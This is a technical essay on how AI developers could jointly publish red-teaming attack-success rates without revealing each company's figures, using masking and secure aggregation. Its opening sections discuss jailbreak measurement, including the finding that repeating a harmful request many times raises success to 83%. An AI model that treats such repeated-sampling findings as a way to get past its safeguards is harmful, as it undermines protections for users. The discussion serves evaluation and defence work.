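One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another on the same model. For the 89%, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one to judge. For the 31%, they judged a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Suppose, similarly, that each of D's attempts is ten tries at the same request, and D records a success if any of them works. If all its requests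 are equally hard and the tries are independent, D's 6.1% corresponds to 0.62% per try, which is about half of A's rate if A counts single tries.

Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama 2 model, 50 times each and with the model's randomness turned up. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for single tries, though with a different judge.

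Test prompts also vary in quality. The same study included ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of them would clearly do so.

Graders add errors of their own. If the true success rate is α, and a grader correctly flags a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then on average

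measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true rates are both 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which two automatic judges often misclassified a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models.

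When true successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If A's grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, about ten of A's 12 recorded successes are false alarms, and its true rate is about 0.2%. With the same grader, D's true rate would be 5.7%, slightly below its measured rate. Each developer can use the formula to correct its own count before masking it, but must first measure the grader's errors on its own model's answers. The correction can't be made after masking, because nobody can tell from the total whose grader made which mistakes.

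*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and reports that many take their definition of success from an earlier dataset or grading tool without stating it. It also compares eight graders on identical model outputs, so any differences in the results must come from the grading. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks.

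Gautam and colleagues estimated how much each part of a test affects scores by varying the model under test, the AI "auditor" that plays the user, and the AI judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model under test accounted for 0.52 of the variation in scores, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25. These figures don't add up to 1 because each sets the other two factors aside. When they let a frontier model serve as auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39, against 0.46 for the model under test. If every developer in a pool used its own auditor and judge, those choices could account for much of the difference between their results.

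One partial remedy is for each developer to run its tests on a shared, publicly available reference model as well as on its own product, and submit the difference between the two scores. A strict judge is strict with both models, so Gautam and colleagues expect much of the disagreement between judges to cancel out. The auditor's influence doesn't cancel in the same way, because a different auditor can change how far apart the two models appear.

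The more reliable remedy is for all the developers to run one agreed evaluation, with the same prompts, number of tries, attacker effort, grader, cutoff and active safeguards. But a developer that knows the prompts can train its model to refuse them. And if the models are already on sale, an outsider with an account on each service could run the agreed test and publish all four results without cryptography. A pool is more useful where outsiders can't test for themselves, such as on unreleased models or on models with their safeguards removed.

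### Evidence that is not a number

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it looks for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody anticipated, and doesn't try to measure how common they are. Such examples can matter more than any measured rate of bad behaviour.

A joint count of failures would be a poor substitute for examples of them. Developers must agree in advance on what to count, but an example can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. It can also show whether a safeguard missed something subtle or something obvious.

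Outside evaluators sometimes see evidence that the public doesn't. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review of part of the company's August report, based only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions. The following month, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several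 plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI safety needs far more concrete evidence before anyone can set serious standards, and that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra reports that private evidence-sharing between AI companies "has been tried and it's very difficult in practice". Companies need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, and a joint rate would not supply that detail. But it would be more precise than the claims Cotra criticises, provided the developers had all run the same test, and they might agree to publish it even if they would never publish the transcripts.

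## What a trusted dealer has to be trusted with

The third premise calls for a dealer that all the developers trust. In the worked example they were relying on it for five separate things:

1. It draws the masks at random, so that nobody can predict them.
2. It makes the masks sum to zero.
3. It delivers each mask to one developer and shows it to nobody else.
4. It deletes its own copies.
5. It never combines what it knows with what the coordinator knows.

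RFC Editor's specification *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* gives a similar list for digital signatures that a group produces jointly. In one version of the scheme, a dealer hands out shares of a signing key, and the participants trust the dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secrets confidential and delete them afterwards.

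A trusted dealer has only the masks 4821, 7390, 1156 and 6633, which it can draw before any developer has run a test. A trusted aggregator would instead receive the true numbers, 12, 30, 7 and 91, and add them up. Joye and Libert (2013), in *A Scalable Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*, point out that the problem is easy if everyone trusts the aggregator. The participants encrypt their data so that only the aggregator can read it, and the aggregator decrypts it and adds it up. Groups use masks when they have nobody they trust with the true numbers.

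### How each part can fail

If the dealer's software generates all four masks from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible starting points, and a coordinator that knows the software can try every one. For each, it subtracts the resulting masks from the four messages and checks whether the results could be real counts, which must add up to exactly 140 without wrapping. Of the trillion sets of numbers that total 140 mod 10,000, only 477,191 pass that test. The chance that any wrong starting point passes is about 4%, so the coordinator will almost always be left with only the true counts, 12, 30, 7 and 91. The masks would still look random to the developers, and probably to the dealer.

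A dealer can also falsify the total without learning anyone's count. If it gives D a mask of 6533 instead of 6633, the masks sum to −100. D sends 6624, the four messages add up to 20,040, and the coordinator reports 40 successful attacks, a rate of 1.0% instead of 3.5%. Nobody can detect this from the messages alone, because honest masks are just as likely to produce 6624 as 6724. D would notice because its own count of 91 exceeds the reported total. But if the dealer lowered the mask by 40 instead of 100, the total would be 100 and the rate 2.5%, and no developer could detect the error from its own count. An honest mistake by the dealer would have the same effect.

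The dealer must deliver each mask privately, because a leaked mask exposes the developer it belongs to. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires a private link to each participant for this reason. If three of the four masks leak, the fourth is exposed too, because all four sum to zero. The signature specification also requires the dealer and the participants to authenticate each other and to protect the shares from tampering. Otherwise someone could pose as the dealer and send out masks that cancel, and the total would look normal even though the impostor knew every mask.

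A dealer that keeps copies of the masks remains a risk for as long as the messages survive. A hack, a court order or a change of ownership could let someone match masks to messages years later. D's message of 6724 is harmless if its mask, 6633, no longer exists anywhere, so D has to delete its own copy as well.

If the dealer sees the masked counts, it can subtract the masks and read all four inputs: 4833 − 4821 = 12, 7420 − 7390 = 30, 1163 − 1156 = 7 and 6724 − 6633 = 91. It may not need the coordinator's help, because if the developers all receive the four messages to check the coordinator's addition, any one of them could pass the messages to the dealer. Publishing the messages for transparency would be worse, since a dealer that had kept its masks could read every input without colluding with anyone.

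### When a developer drops out

Without D's message, the coordinator gets only 3416, which is useless because it is the true sum, 49, plus three masks that no longer cancel.

The dealer could let the group finish the round by releasing D's mask. Adding 6633 to 3416 gives 10,049, or 49 mod 10,000, which is the total for A, B and C. But if D's message was only delayed and 6724 arrives an hour later, the coordinator can subtract 6633 and learn D's private value, 91, even though everyone followed the rules. A malicious coordinator could do this deliberately by falsely claiming that D's message was missing and asking for the mask.

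Starting again without D has the same flaw. The dealer gives A, B and C new masks, and they get a total of 49. The coordinator still has their messages from the first attempt. When D's late message arrives, it completes that first set, and the four messages add up to 140. Subtracting 49 from 140 gives D's input, 91.

Four companies reporting once a quarter can wait for D. But then any developer can block the joint figure by not reporting, and the one with the worst result has the most reason to do so.

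### Keys that last for many rounds

With ordinary masks, the dealer has to either return every quarter to issue new masks or leave behind a long list of them. Shi, Chan and colleagues (2011) showed in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* how a dealer could do the setup once for any number of rounds.

In a simplified version, the four masks in the example serve as permanent keys, and in one round each developer multiplies their key by 3. Mod 10,000, the results are 4463, 2170, 3468 and 9899, which sum to 20,000 and so still cancel. Any other whole number would also work, because the keys sum to zero mod 10,000 and a multiple of zero is zero. Using a different multiplier each round would give the developers new masks without the dealer.

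This version isn't secure, because a coordinator that knew the multipliers could scale the messages from two rounds until their masks matched, then subtract one from the other. Shi and colleagues avoid this by putting the numbers in exponents. In round *t*, a participant with key *s* and count *x* sends

*c* = *g*ˣ · *H*(*t*)ˢ.

Here *g* is a public number, and *H* is a public function that turns the round number into another, random-looking number. Both belong to a mathematical group in which raising a number to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is too hard for any existing computer if the exponent is large. When the coordinator multiplies the messages together, the exponents add up. The keys sum to zero, so *H*(*t*) disappears and only *g* to the power of the total remains. (In the basic scheme the coordinator has a key too, and all the keys together sum to zero. In the variant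 described here, anyone who has the messages can read the total.)

The coordinator can then find the total by trying possible exponents, since the total is small. Shi and colleagues estimated 0.3 milliseconds per try, so testing every possible total from 0 to 4,000 would take just over a second. Joye and Libert's scheme uses a different kind of group, in which the coordinator can find a total of any size with one short calculation.

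Each developer now stores one key, sends one message per round and never has to contact the others. In return, the group has to accept some restrictions:

- Membership is fixed. If a fifth developer joins or D leaves, the dealer has to return and set up new keys. This would be a nuisance for an industry pool that hoped to grow.
- Everyone has to report. Shi and colleagues argue that this follows from their definition of privacy. If the coordinator could compute a total without D, it could do so even when D had reported, and find D's count by subtraction.
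- Each developer can send only one message per round, because a correction under the same round number would reuse the mask.

Joye and Libert's scheme has the same fixed membership and the same problem with missing reports.

For a pool of four, a list of masks is arguably safer than permanent keys. D can delete each mask after using it, so a thief who breaks into its computers in the fifth year finds only masks for future rounds. A thief who found a permanent key could read every message D had ever sent, and so could a dealer that kept the keys. In *Private and Dynamic Time-Series Data Aggregation with Trust Relaxation*, Leontiadis, Elkhiyaoui and Molva object to Joye and Libert's scheme partly because a dealer that distributes the keys can decrypt the data. They consider such a dealer unrealistic for many applications.

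### Why not let the dealer add the numbers?

If the developers trust the dealer to supply masks and handle dropouts every quarter, they could skip the masks, send it 12, 30, 7 and 91, and let it add them.

A trusted aggregator could also give them statistics that sums can't provide, such as the highest rate, and could ask D whether its grader was too strict. Alexandru and Pappas accept the objection and rule out a dealer that is online at every step because it "could act as a trusted aggregator".

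They propose that the dealer calculate the masks for many rounds in advance and then leave. *On the Power of Correlated Randomness in Secure Computation*, by Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. In its setting, outside servers supply random values only before the participants' inputs are known, whereas a trusted party would handle the inputs. Joye and Libert's dealer also stays offline after the initial setup.

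A dealer like this needs less trust than a trusted aggregator because its masks reveal nothing without the messages. Someone who broke into the aggregator would get all four counts, but with masks they would have to break into both the dealer and the coordinator. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of a serious breach over ten years, and the two risks were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 400. The risks would not be independent if the dealer and the coordinator shared a cloud provider or contractor.

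But the developers have to trust the dealer just as much for accuracy, since it can still hand out masks that don't cancel. The dealer also can't delete everything and leave if it may need to release D's mask when D drops out. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing only if every member of the pool always reports and the dealer and coordinator are truly separate. Four large companies could probably manage to report every time, but whether the dealer and coordinator are separate depends on which organisations take those roles.

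Much recent theoretical work assumes an offline dealer of this kind. Li, Zhang and Caire (2025), in *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion*, describe the assumption as standard and widely adopted, and note that the key server distributes its keys only once. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also includes a trusted key server. Both papers study how little communication and randomness a protocol can use, which they can do without settling who would run the key server, so they are not evidence that competing companies could find a dealer they all trust. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call the assumption impractical for real federated learning because it relies on a fully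 trusted outsider, and have the participants exchange keys with each other instead.

### Using several dealers

The developers can rely less on any one dealer by using two. Suppose a second dealer draws the masks 3312, 874, 9050 and 6764, which also sum to 20,000. Each developer then adds both of its masks to its count.

| Developer | Count | First dealer's mask | Second dealer's mask | Message |
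|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4821 | 3312 | 8145 |
| B | 30 | 7390 | 874 | 8294 |
| C | 7 | 1156 | 9050 | 213 |
| D | 91 | 6633 | 6764 | 3488 |
| Sum mod 10,000 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 |

If the first dealer sees D's message of 3488 and subtracts its own mask, it gets 6855, but the second dealer's mask still hides the 91. The two dealers would have to collude to recover it. Using two dealers also protects against a bad random number generator, because the sum of the two masks is unpredictable as long as one of them is.

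With two dealers, the counts stay secret as long as one dealer is honest, but the total is more likely to be wrong because either dealer can corrupt it through dishonesty or carelessness. The developers also depend on both dealers to deliver their masks.

Ishai and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, called commodity-based cryptography, in which participants buy their random values from several outside servers. Privacy holds as long as no more than an agreed number of the servers are corrupt, and the servers need no information about each other. *TaaS* (Smart and Tanguy, 2019) proposes a service of this kind, run by cloud companies, that would supply the random values for more general secure computations. Participants could choose their suppliers at the time of each computation.

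Alexandru and Pappas extend this idea by letting every participant act as a dealer. Each one draws a set of masks that sums to zero, keeps one mask and sends the rest to the others. Each participant then adds up the masks it holds. A developer no longer has to trust any outsider, because its own random numbers help to hide its count. Acting as a dealer gives it no new power to distort the total, since it could already do so by entering a false count.

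In Alexandru and Pappas's version, the protection against collusion weakens if some participants can't contact each other directly, because those participants then receive masks from fewer others. Alexandru and Pappas fix this by passing encrypted masks through the coordinator, which takes an extra round of communication. Four developers could easily contact each other directly.

Leontiadis and colleagues divide the work between two parties instead. Each user creates its own key, sends encrypted data to the aggregator, and sends a disguised version of the key to a second party called the collector. The collector combines the disguised keys and gives the result to the aggregator, which can then read the total. Users can join, leave or miss a round without anyone else changing keys. But users still have to trust the aggregator and the collector never to collude, and the collector has to take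 part in every round.

### Checking that the masks cancel

The developers can test a dealer's accuracy by asking for far more masks than they need. Suppose the dealer delivers 100 sets. The developers pick one set at random to keep, share their masks from the other 99, and check that each of those sets sums to zero. If the dealer has spoiled only one set, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developers will keep it and miss the fraud. If the dealer has spoiled two or more, they are certain to find at least one. The dealer should sign every mask, so that a developer can't discredit the dealer by lying about which masks arrived.

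The signature specification uses a different check, in which the dealer publishes values calculated from its secrets, and each participant stops if its share doesn't match them or if other participants have received different values. A dealer of masks could similarly publish *g*ʳ for each mask *r*. With a suitable modulus, the four values multiply to 1 only if the masks sum to zero.

Copying that method directly would reveal the counts. The coordinator knows D's message, *x* + *r*, so it can calculate *g* to that power and divide by the published *g*ʳ. This leaves *g*ˣ, and D made only 1,500 attempts, so the coordinator can find *x* by trying all 1,501 possible values. Signing keys don't have this weakness because they are far too large to guess. For masks, the dealer would have to mix a second random number into each published value to hide the count.

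Both checks can catch a dealer whose masks don't cancel, but neither can show that the dealer has deleted its copies. The signature specification requires the dealer to delete the secrets, but the participants have to trust that it has.

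## Protocols that work without a trusted dealer

Without a dealer, the developers can create pairwise masks themselves. Two developers agree on a random number, then one adds it to its count and the other subtracts it from its own. The number cancels when the coordinator adds up the messages.

### Masks agreed in pairs

In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed a protocol of this kind for banks. They argue that regulators lacked early warning of the 2007–2009 financial crisis partly because banks treat figures such as their borrowing as trade secrets. Industry-wide totals could have given that warning without revealing any one bank's figures.

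In one such protocol, each private number lies between 0 and 1, and with three parties the arithmetic is modulo 3. Each party privately sends each of the others a random number between 0 and 3. It then adds the random numbers it received to its private number, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result.

| Party | Private number | Received | Given out | Published (mod 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
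| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.5 |

Party 1's result is −2 before wrapping. The three published numbers add up to 3.6, which is 0.6 mod 3, the correct total.

Abbe and colleagues also demonstrated the protocol on public figures for real-estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The protocol needs at least three members, because in a group of two, each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

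The four AI developers need only one random number per pair, which serves as the mask. Suppose the developer whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask and the other subtracts it, mod 10,000.

| Developer | Count | Masks shared with the other three | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +3105 (B), +8842 (C), +517 (D) | 2476 |
| B | 30 | −3105 (A), +6290 (C), +4473 (D) | 7688 |
| C | 7 | −8842 (A), −6290 (B), +9036 (D) | 3911 |
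| D | 91 | −517 (A), −4473 (B), −9036 (C) | 6065 |
| Sum mod 10,000 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

Abbe and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody colludes, but pairwise masks still protect the counts well when some parties do. If A and B give the coordinator all their masks, it can remove 517 and 4473 from D's message, but the mask 9036, which only C and D know, still hides D's count. The colluders learn only that C and D have 98 between them, which A and B could have worked out from the total.

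Pairwise masks also remove the dealer's power to falsify the total, without giving the developers any new power to do so.

### The version for phones

Bonawitz and colleagues adapted pairwise masks to phones, where the problem is much harder. Each phone may have a million numbers to submit and a thousand partners. It can't contact the other phones directly, and it may lose its connection at any moment.

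Diffie–Hellman key agreement lets two phones agree on a secret through a coordinator that reads everything they send. It uses powers in modular arithmetic. Suppose the modulus is 47 and the public base is 5. One phone secretly picks the exponent 6 and announces 5⁶, which is 21 mod 47. The other secretly picks 9 and announces 5⁹, which is 40 mod 47. The first phone raises 40 to the power 6, and the second raises 21 to the power 9. Both get 8, because both have calculated 5⁵⁴ mod 47. With numbers this small, the coordinator could find the secret exponents by trying them all, but real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible. The announced number is called a public key, and the secret exponent is called a private key.

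The phones use the shared secret as a seed, a short random value that a standard program expands into a stream of random-looking numbers as long as the data. This stream serves as the mask. Two phones with the same seed get the same stream, so they never have to send each other a million random numbers, but secrecy is no longer perfect.

If a phone drops out after the others have applied the masks they share with it, those masks no longer cancel. The coordinator could ask every remaining phone for its seed, but another phone might drop out before answering, and repairing that gap would take another round. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone split its private key into secret shares beforehand and give one to each of the others. A secret can be the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line,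 any two points are enough to find the secret, while one point alone reveals nothing; more complicated curves need more points. When a phone drops out, enough of the others send in their shares for the coordinator to rebuild the missing phone's key and remove the leftover masks.

This repair would expose a message that was merely late, just as a dealer would by releasing a missing developer's mask. So each phone also adds a personal mask, generated from a seed that it has split into shares in the same way. Suppose D's personal mask is 2718, so that D sends 8783 instead of 6065. If the message arrives on time, the others release their shares of the seed, and the coordinator subtracts 2718. If D appears to have dropped out, they release their shares of D's private key instead. If D's message then arrives late, the coordinator can subtract D's pairwise masks, which total 5974, but the result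 is 2809, which still hides the 91.

This works only if nobody releases both kinds of share for the same phone. A malicious coordinator could tell some phones that D had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and collect enough shares of each kind to remove both masks. To prevent this, the phones sign the list of who has reported and release shares only after seeing that enough others have signed the same list. The number of shares needed also has to be high enough. For four participants, one of whom may be colluding with the coordinator, Bonawitz and colleagues' rule gives three. The group can then lose one member and still get a total, which will include at least two honest participants.

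The protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers unprotected for 1,024 phones with about a million 16-bit numbers each, and 1.98 times as much for 16,384 phones with about 17 million numbers each. In the first case, most of the increase comes from the ten extra bits per number that keep the total from wrapping around, while keys and shares add little. The coordinator's computing time grows sharply when phones drop out. With 500 phones and 100,000 numbers each, it rose from two seconds with no dropouts to 143 seconds when 30% dropped out.

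For four developers with two numbers each, the same formula gives a 193-fold increase, but this comes to less than 800 bytes per developer.

### What four companies need

Most of this machinery solves problems that four large companies don't have.

| Part | Why phones need it | Use to four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | They can't talk to each other privately | Convenient, though staff could exchange random numbers themselves |
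| Seeds | They submit very long lists of numbers | One setup can last for years |
| Secret shares | Some phones always drop out | Only if the pool won't wait for a late member |
| Personal masks | Messages arrive late | Essential if the pool uses secret shares |
| Signed list of who reported | The coordinator may lie about dropouts | Essential if the pool uses secret shares |

The simplest workable pool therefore uses the protocol for banks, plus a secure way for each pair of developers to communicate. Its main weakness is that any developer can block the total by not reporting. To prevent this, the pool should adopt the last three parts together. Adding secret shares without personal masks would be worse than leaving the weakness in place, because it would expose late messages.

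A pool that keeps its seeds for more than one quarter also has to be careful about repairs. In the protocol for phones, the coordinator rebuilds the private key of any participant that drops out. If D kept using that key, the coordinator could calculate D's pairwise masks for every later quarter. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a system designed for many rounds, solves this by combining each pair's long-term secret with the round number to make a fresh seed, so a repair reveals only the seeds for that round.

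### The fewest possible messages

An October 2026 paper by Sun gives the exact minimum resources needed to add private numbers without a dealer. This minimum depends on how many parties might collude.

If no developers collude, four messages and one random number are enough to total their counts privately. Suppose D picks 5,000 at random and sends it to A. A adds 12 and sends 5,012 to B, B adds 30 and sends 5,042 to C, and C adds 7 and sends 5,049 back to D. D subtracts 5,000 and adds its own 91 to get 140. But A and C can together find B's count by subtracting the number A sent to B from the number B sent to C.

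Protecting against collusion between any two developers requires six messages and three random numbers. A, B and C use three messages to agree on pairwise masks, then each sends its masked count to D. When D adds these counts, the masks cancel to give 49, which D could have worked out from the total. For everyone to learn the total, D must send it to the other three, and no protocol can avoid these three extra messages.

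Researchers already knew the answers for these two cases, and Sun's result covers the cases in between, which arise with five or more parties. With *K* parties, of whom up to *T* might collude, the minimum is *K*(*K* − 1)/(*K* − *T*) messages and *T*(*K* − 1)/(*K* − *T*) random numbers for each total, for any *T* up to *K* − 2. Six developers who want protection against three colluders need ten messages and five random numbers per total, provided they compute several totals at once. Protection against four colluders requires 15 messages and ten random numbers per total.

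Large companies can easily send a few extra messages, so reducing the number hardly matters to a pool. The result is more useful as evidence that the developers can keep the number of messages low without a dealer. But these protocols offer no protection if D collects the messages and announces a false total.

### Servers and committees that must not collude

Another way to replace the dealer is to split each count between two servers run by different organisations. D could split 91 into 6200 and 3891, which add up to 91 mod 10,000. It draws the first part at random, so neither part reveals anything alone. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and adding the two sums mod 10,000 gives the total. If a developer doesn't report, both servers can leave it out. But if the servers collude, they can read every count.

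*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) points out that both servers have to process as much data as all the participants send, so the organisations running them must be well resourced as well as independent. When participants send only a few counts, resources aren't a concern, but the organisations must still be independent. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol for federated learning, argues that a company can rarely isolate its own servers from each other in practice, and that using outside servers creates engineering work and operational risks.

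That objection is weaker for a pool of rivals than for a company collecting data from its users, because the pool already includes several organisations with good reasons to keep secrets from each other. Two of the developers, A and B, could run the servers, but C and D would then have to trust them not to collude.

Willow uses a single main server and a committee. Participants encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them without decrypting them. The committee's members hold shares of a key and help the server decrypt only the sum. The numbers stay private as long as fewer than half of the members are corrupt. Each participant sends one message whenever it is ready. This matters for phones because the first to check in may have disconnected by the time the last arrive. If ten phones check in each second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes.

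*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses a committee that can change for every total. Each member sends one message and keeps no data afterwards. The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the members are corrupt or absent.

According to Bell-Clark and colleagues, a protocol in which each participant sends only one message cannot rely on the server alone for privacy. Another party must be able to stop the server from computing one total with a given participant's input and another without it.

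In a pool of four, the developers would probably have to form the committee themselves. "Fewer than a third" would then mean at most one developer. The pool could appoint outsiders instead, but it would need to be confident that most of them would stay honest.

### Enclaves that handle only masks

A secure enclave, the kind of sealed hardware that Trask and colleagues used in their pilot, can also take over part of the dealer's job. Participants can use attestation to check which program the enclave is running. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. If the source code is public, participants can build the program themselves and check that its hash matches.

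*PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021) describes a system that Meta built to train models on phones. Each phone chooses its own mask, sends the masked data to an ordinary server, and sends the mask's 16-byte seed to an enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave recreates the masks and adds them up. Once enough phones have contributed, it gives the server the sum of the masks and ignores all further messages. The server subtracts that sum from the sum of the masked data.

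The enclave handles only seeds because moving large amounts of data into it is slow. Huba and colleagues estimate that moving full updates from 1,000 phones into it would take about 6.5 seconds for a 20-megabyte model. A developer's two counts are smaller than a seed, so sending seeds instead would not make a pool faster. It would still add some protection, because anyone who broke into the enclave would get masks without counts, but this protection is much weaker if the same organisation runs both the server and the machine that contains the enclave.

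Attestation also helps the developers check that the dealer doesn't keep or leak the masks, which they can't do with a human dealer. They can read the enclave's code and see that it never releases an individual seed. But this evidence depends on the hardware being secure. Huba and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the signed hash, tamper with the running program, or read the enclave's memory from outside.

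Attackers have broken such assumptions before. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) report that researchers regularly discover side channels, which let an attacker infer protected data from traces such as timing or memory use patterns. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more.

Google's own system, announced in May 2026, combines an enclave with small committees of phones. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the data stays encrypted even inside the enclave until the system has added it up. The committees then help to decrypt the total, with noise added for differential privacy. Breaking into the enclave is therefore not enough to read one phone's data, but the system still depends on committee members not colluding. Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but their use was limited because phones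 had to stay online through several rounds.

Google is applying the new system to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Engineers want to measure how well its classifiers work across many phones without seeing the content that triggered them. A pool of safety evaluations has a similar purpose, but its results come from competitors rather than from the phones of one company's users.

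### Who vouches for the keys and the participants

Key agreement protects D only if the public keys it receives belong to A, B and C. If the coordinator passes the keys along, it can replace all three with its own. D will then share its masks with the coordinator, which can remove them and read D's 91. Secret shares don't help, because D will unknowingly give those to the coordinator too. The attack works however many participants there seem to be. Bonawitz and colleagues describe it as a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many.

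The usual defence is a public key infrastructure, a system that reliably links each key to its owner. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest a public bulletin board on which each participant can register a key only for itself. Otherwise, participants must trust the coordinator to pass on the first set of keys honestly. Flamingo also needs a trusted directory, and a trusted source of randomness to choose the phones on its committee. In Willow, only the committee members need keys that others can verify.

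Four well-known companies can solve this problem fairly easily by publishing their keys on their own websites or having their staff exchange them in person. They would no longer need a dealer to supply secret masks, but each would still have to trust the other companies' websites or staff to provide the right keys.

Verifying keys doesn't stop a coordinator from inventing participants. A coordinator could set up three shell companies, register a real key for each, and invite D to join a pool with them. The shell companies would all enter 0, so the total would be D's count. A directory can confirm that a key belongs to a company called E, but not that E builds AI models or is independent of the coordinator. The pool therefore needs a fixed list of members, and each developer should check the list before masking anything. Checking is easy with four well-known developers, but harder if the pool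 admits start-ups the others have never heard of.

### When participants get different instructions

A coordinator can also isolate a real participant without breaking the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that this is possible even when the secure aggregation is perfect. Secrecy proofs assume that the coordinator has no control over the inputs, but in federated learning, participants compute their inputs from a model that the coordinator sends them. A malicious coordinator can send the real model to one participant and send the others versions altered so that their updates are all zeros. The sum is then the target's private update, regardless of how many participants there are.

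A pool of developers has the same weakness if the coordinator distributes the evaluation instructions. Suppose it sends D the real test, but sends A, B and C a definition of success so strict that no attack can meet it. A, B and C enter 0, so the total is D's result, 91. Unlike phones, the developers have staff who read the instructions and might well notice that something was wrong. But the coordinator could instead send A, B and C an old test on which their results are already public, and subtract those results from the total to get D's.

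Teams can also end up with different instructions by mistake. If D's team uses last quarter's version of the test, the pool will publish a total that mixes two different measurements without anyone knowing.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest making the masks depend on what the coordinator sent, and Flamingo adopts this idea. Each pair of participants combines its shared seed with a hash of the model, then expands the result into a mask. In a pool, the developers would instead hash the agreed evaluation document, which could also list the members. If all four have the same document, the masks cancel.

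If D has a different document, its masks change and the total becomes random. Suppose D sends 1479 instead of 6065. The four messages then add up to 5554 mod 10,000, which must be wrong because there were only 4,000 attempts. But a random total has about a 40% chance of being 4,000 or less and looking plausible. With a 64-bit modulus, that chance is practically zero, so a pool should choose a large modulus even though its counts are small.

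This check requires no extra messages, but a single extra space in D's copy would ruin the total, so the developers would have to agree on an exact file. They could instead sign their copies and send them to each other before starting, which is similar to another remedy that Pasquini and colleagues propose. Companies can do this easily, but phones can't because all their messages go through the coordinator.

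Both remedies depend on trusted public keys, because a coordinator that can impersonate A, B and C can also fake their copies of the document. Neither shows that D followed the instructions it received. They also can't detect a bad test that the coordinator sends to everyone, since the four copies would match.

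## What the total reveals when few developers take part

A, B and C can work out D's count even if every mask cancels, every key is genuine and all four developers follow the same instructions. They can subtract their combined 49 successful attacks from the joint total of 140, which leaves 91 for D.

Secure aggregation hides everything except the total, but it can't limit what the total reveals, whatever masks, dealers or committees are used.

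### How many colluders a pool can withstand

If only two developers take part, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. In a larger pool, if all the developers but one collude, they can subtract their combined numbers from the total to get the remaining developer's.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general limit. In their setting, *K* participants all learn the total, and a curious one can obtain the inputs and masks of up to *T* others. Their secrecy result requires *K* to be at least 3 and *T* to be at most *K* − 3, so at least two developers must stay outside the coalition. Two developers in a pool of four, or four in a pool of six, can therefore collude and learn only the sum of the other two developers' inputs. Zhang and colleagues explain that one more colluder reduces the problem to the two-party case, where the total reveals the remaining developer's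 input.

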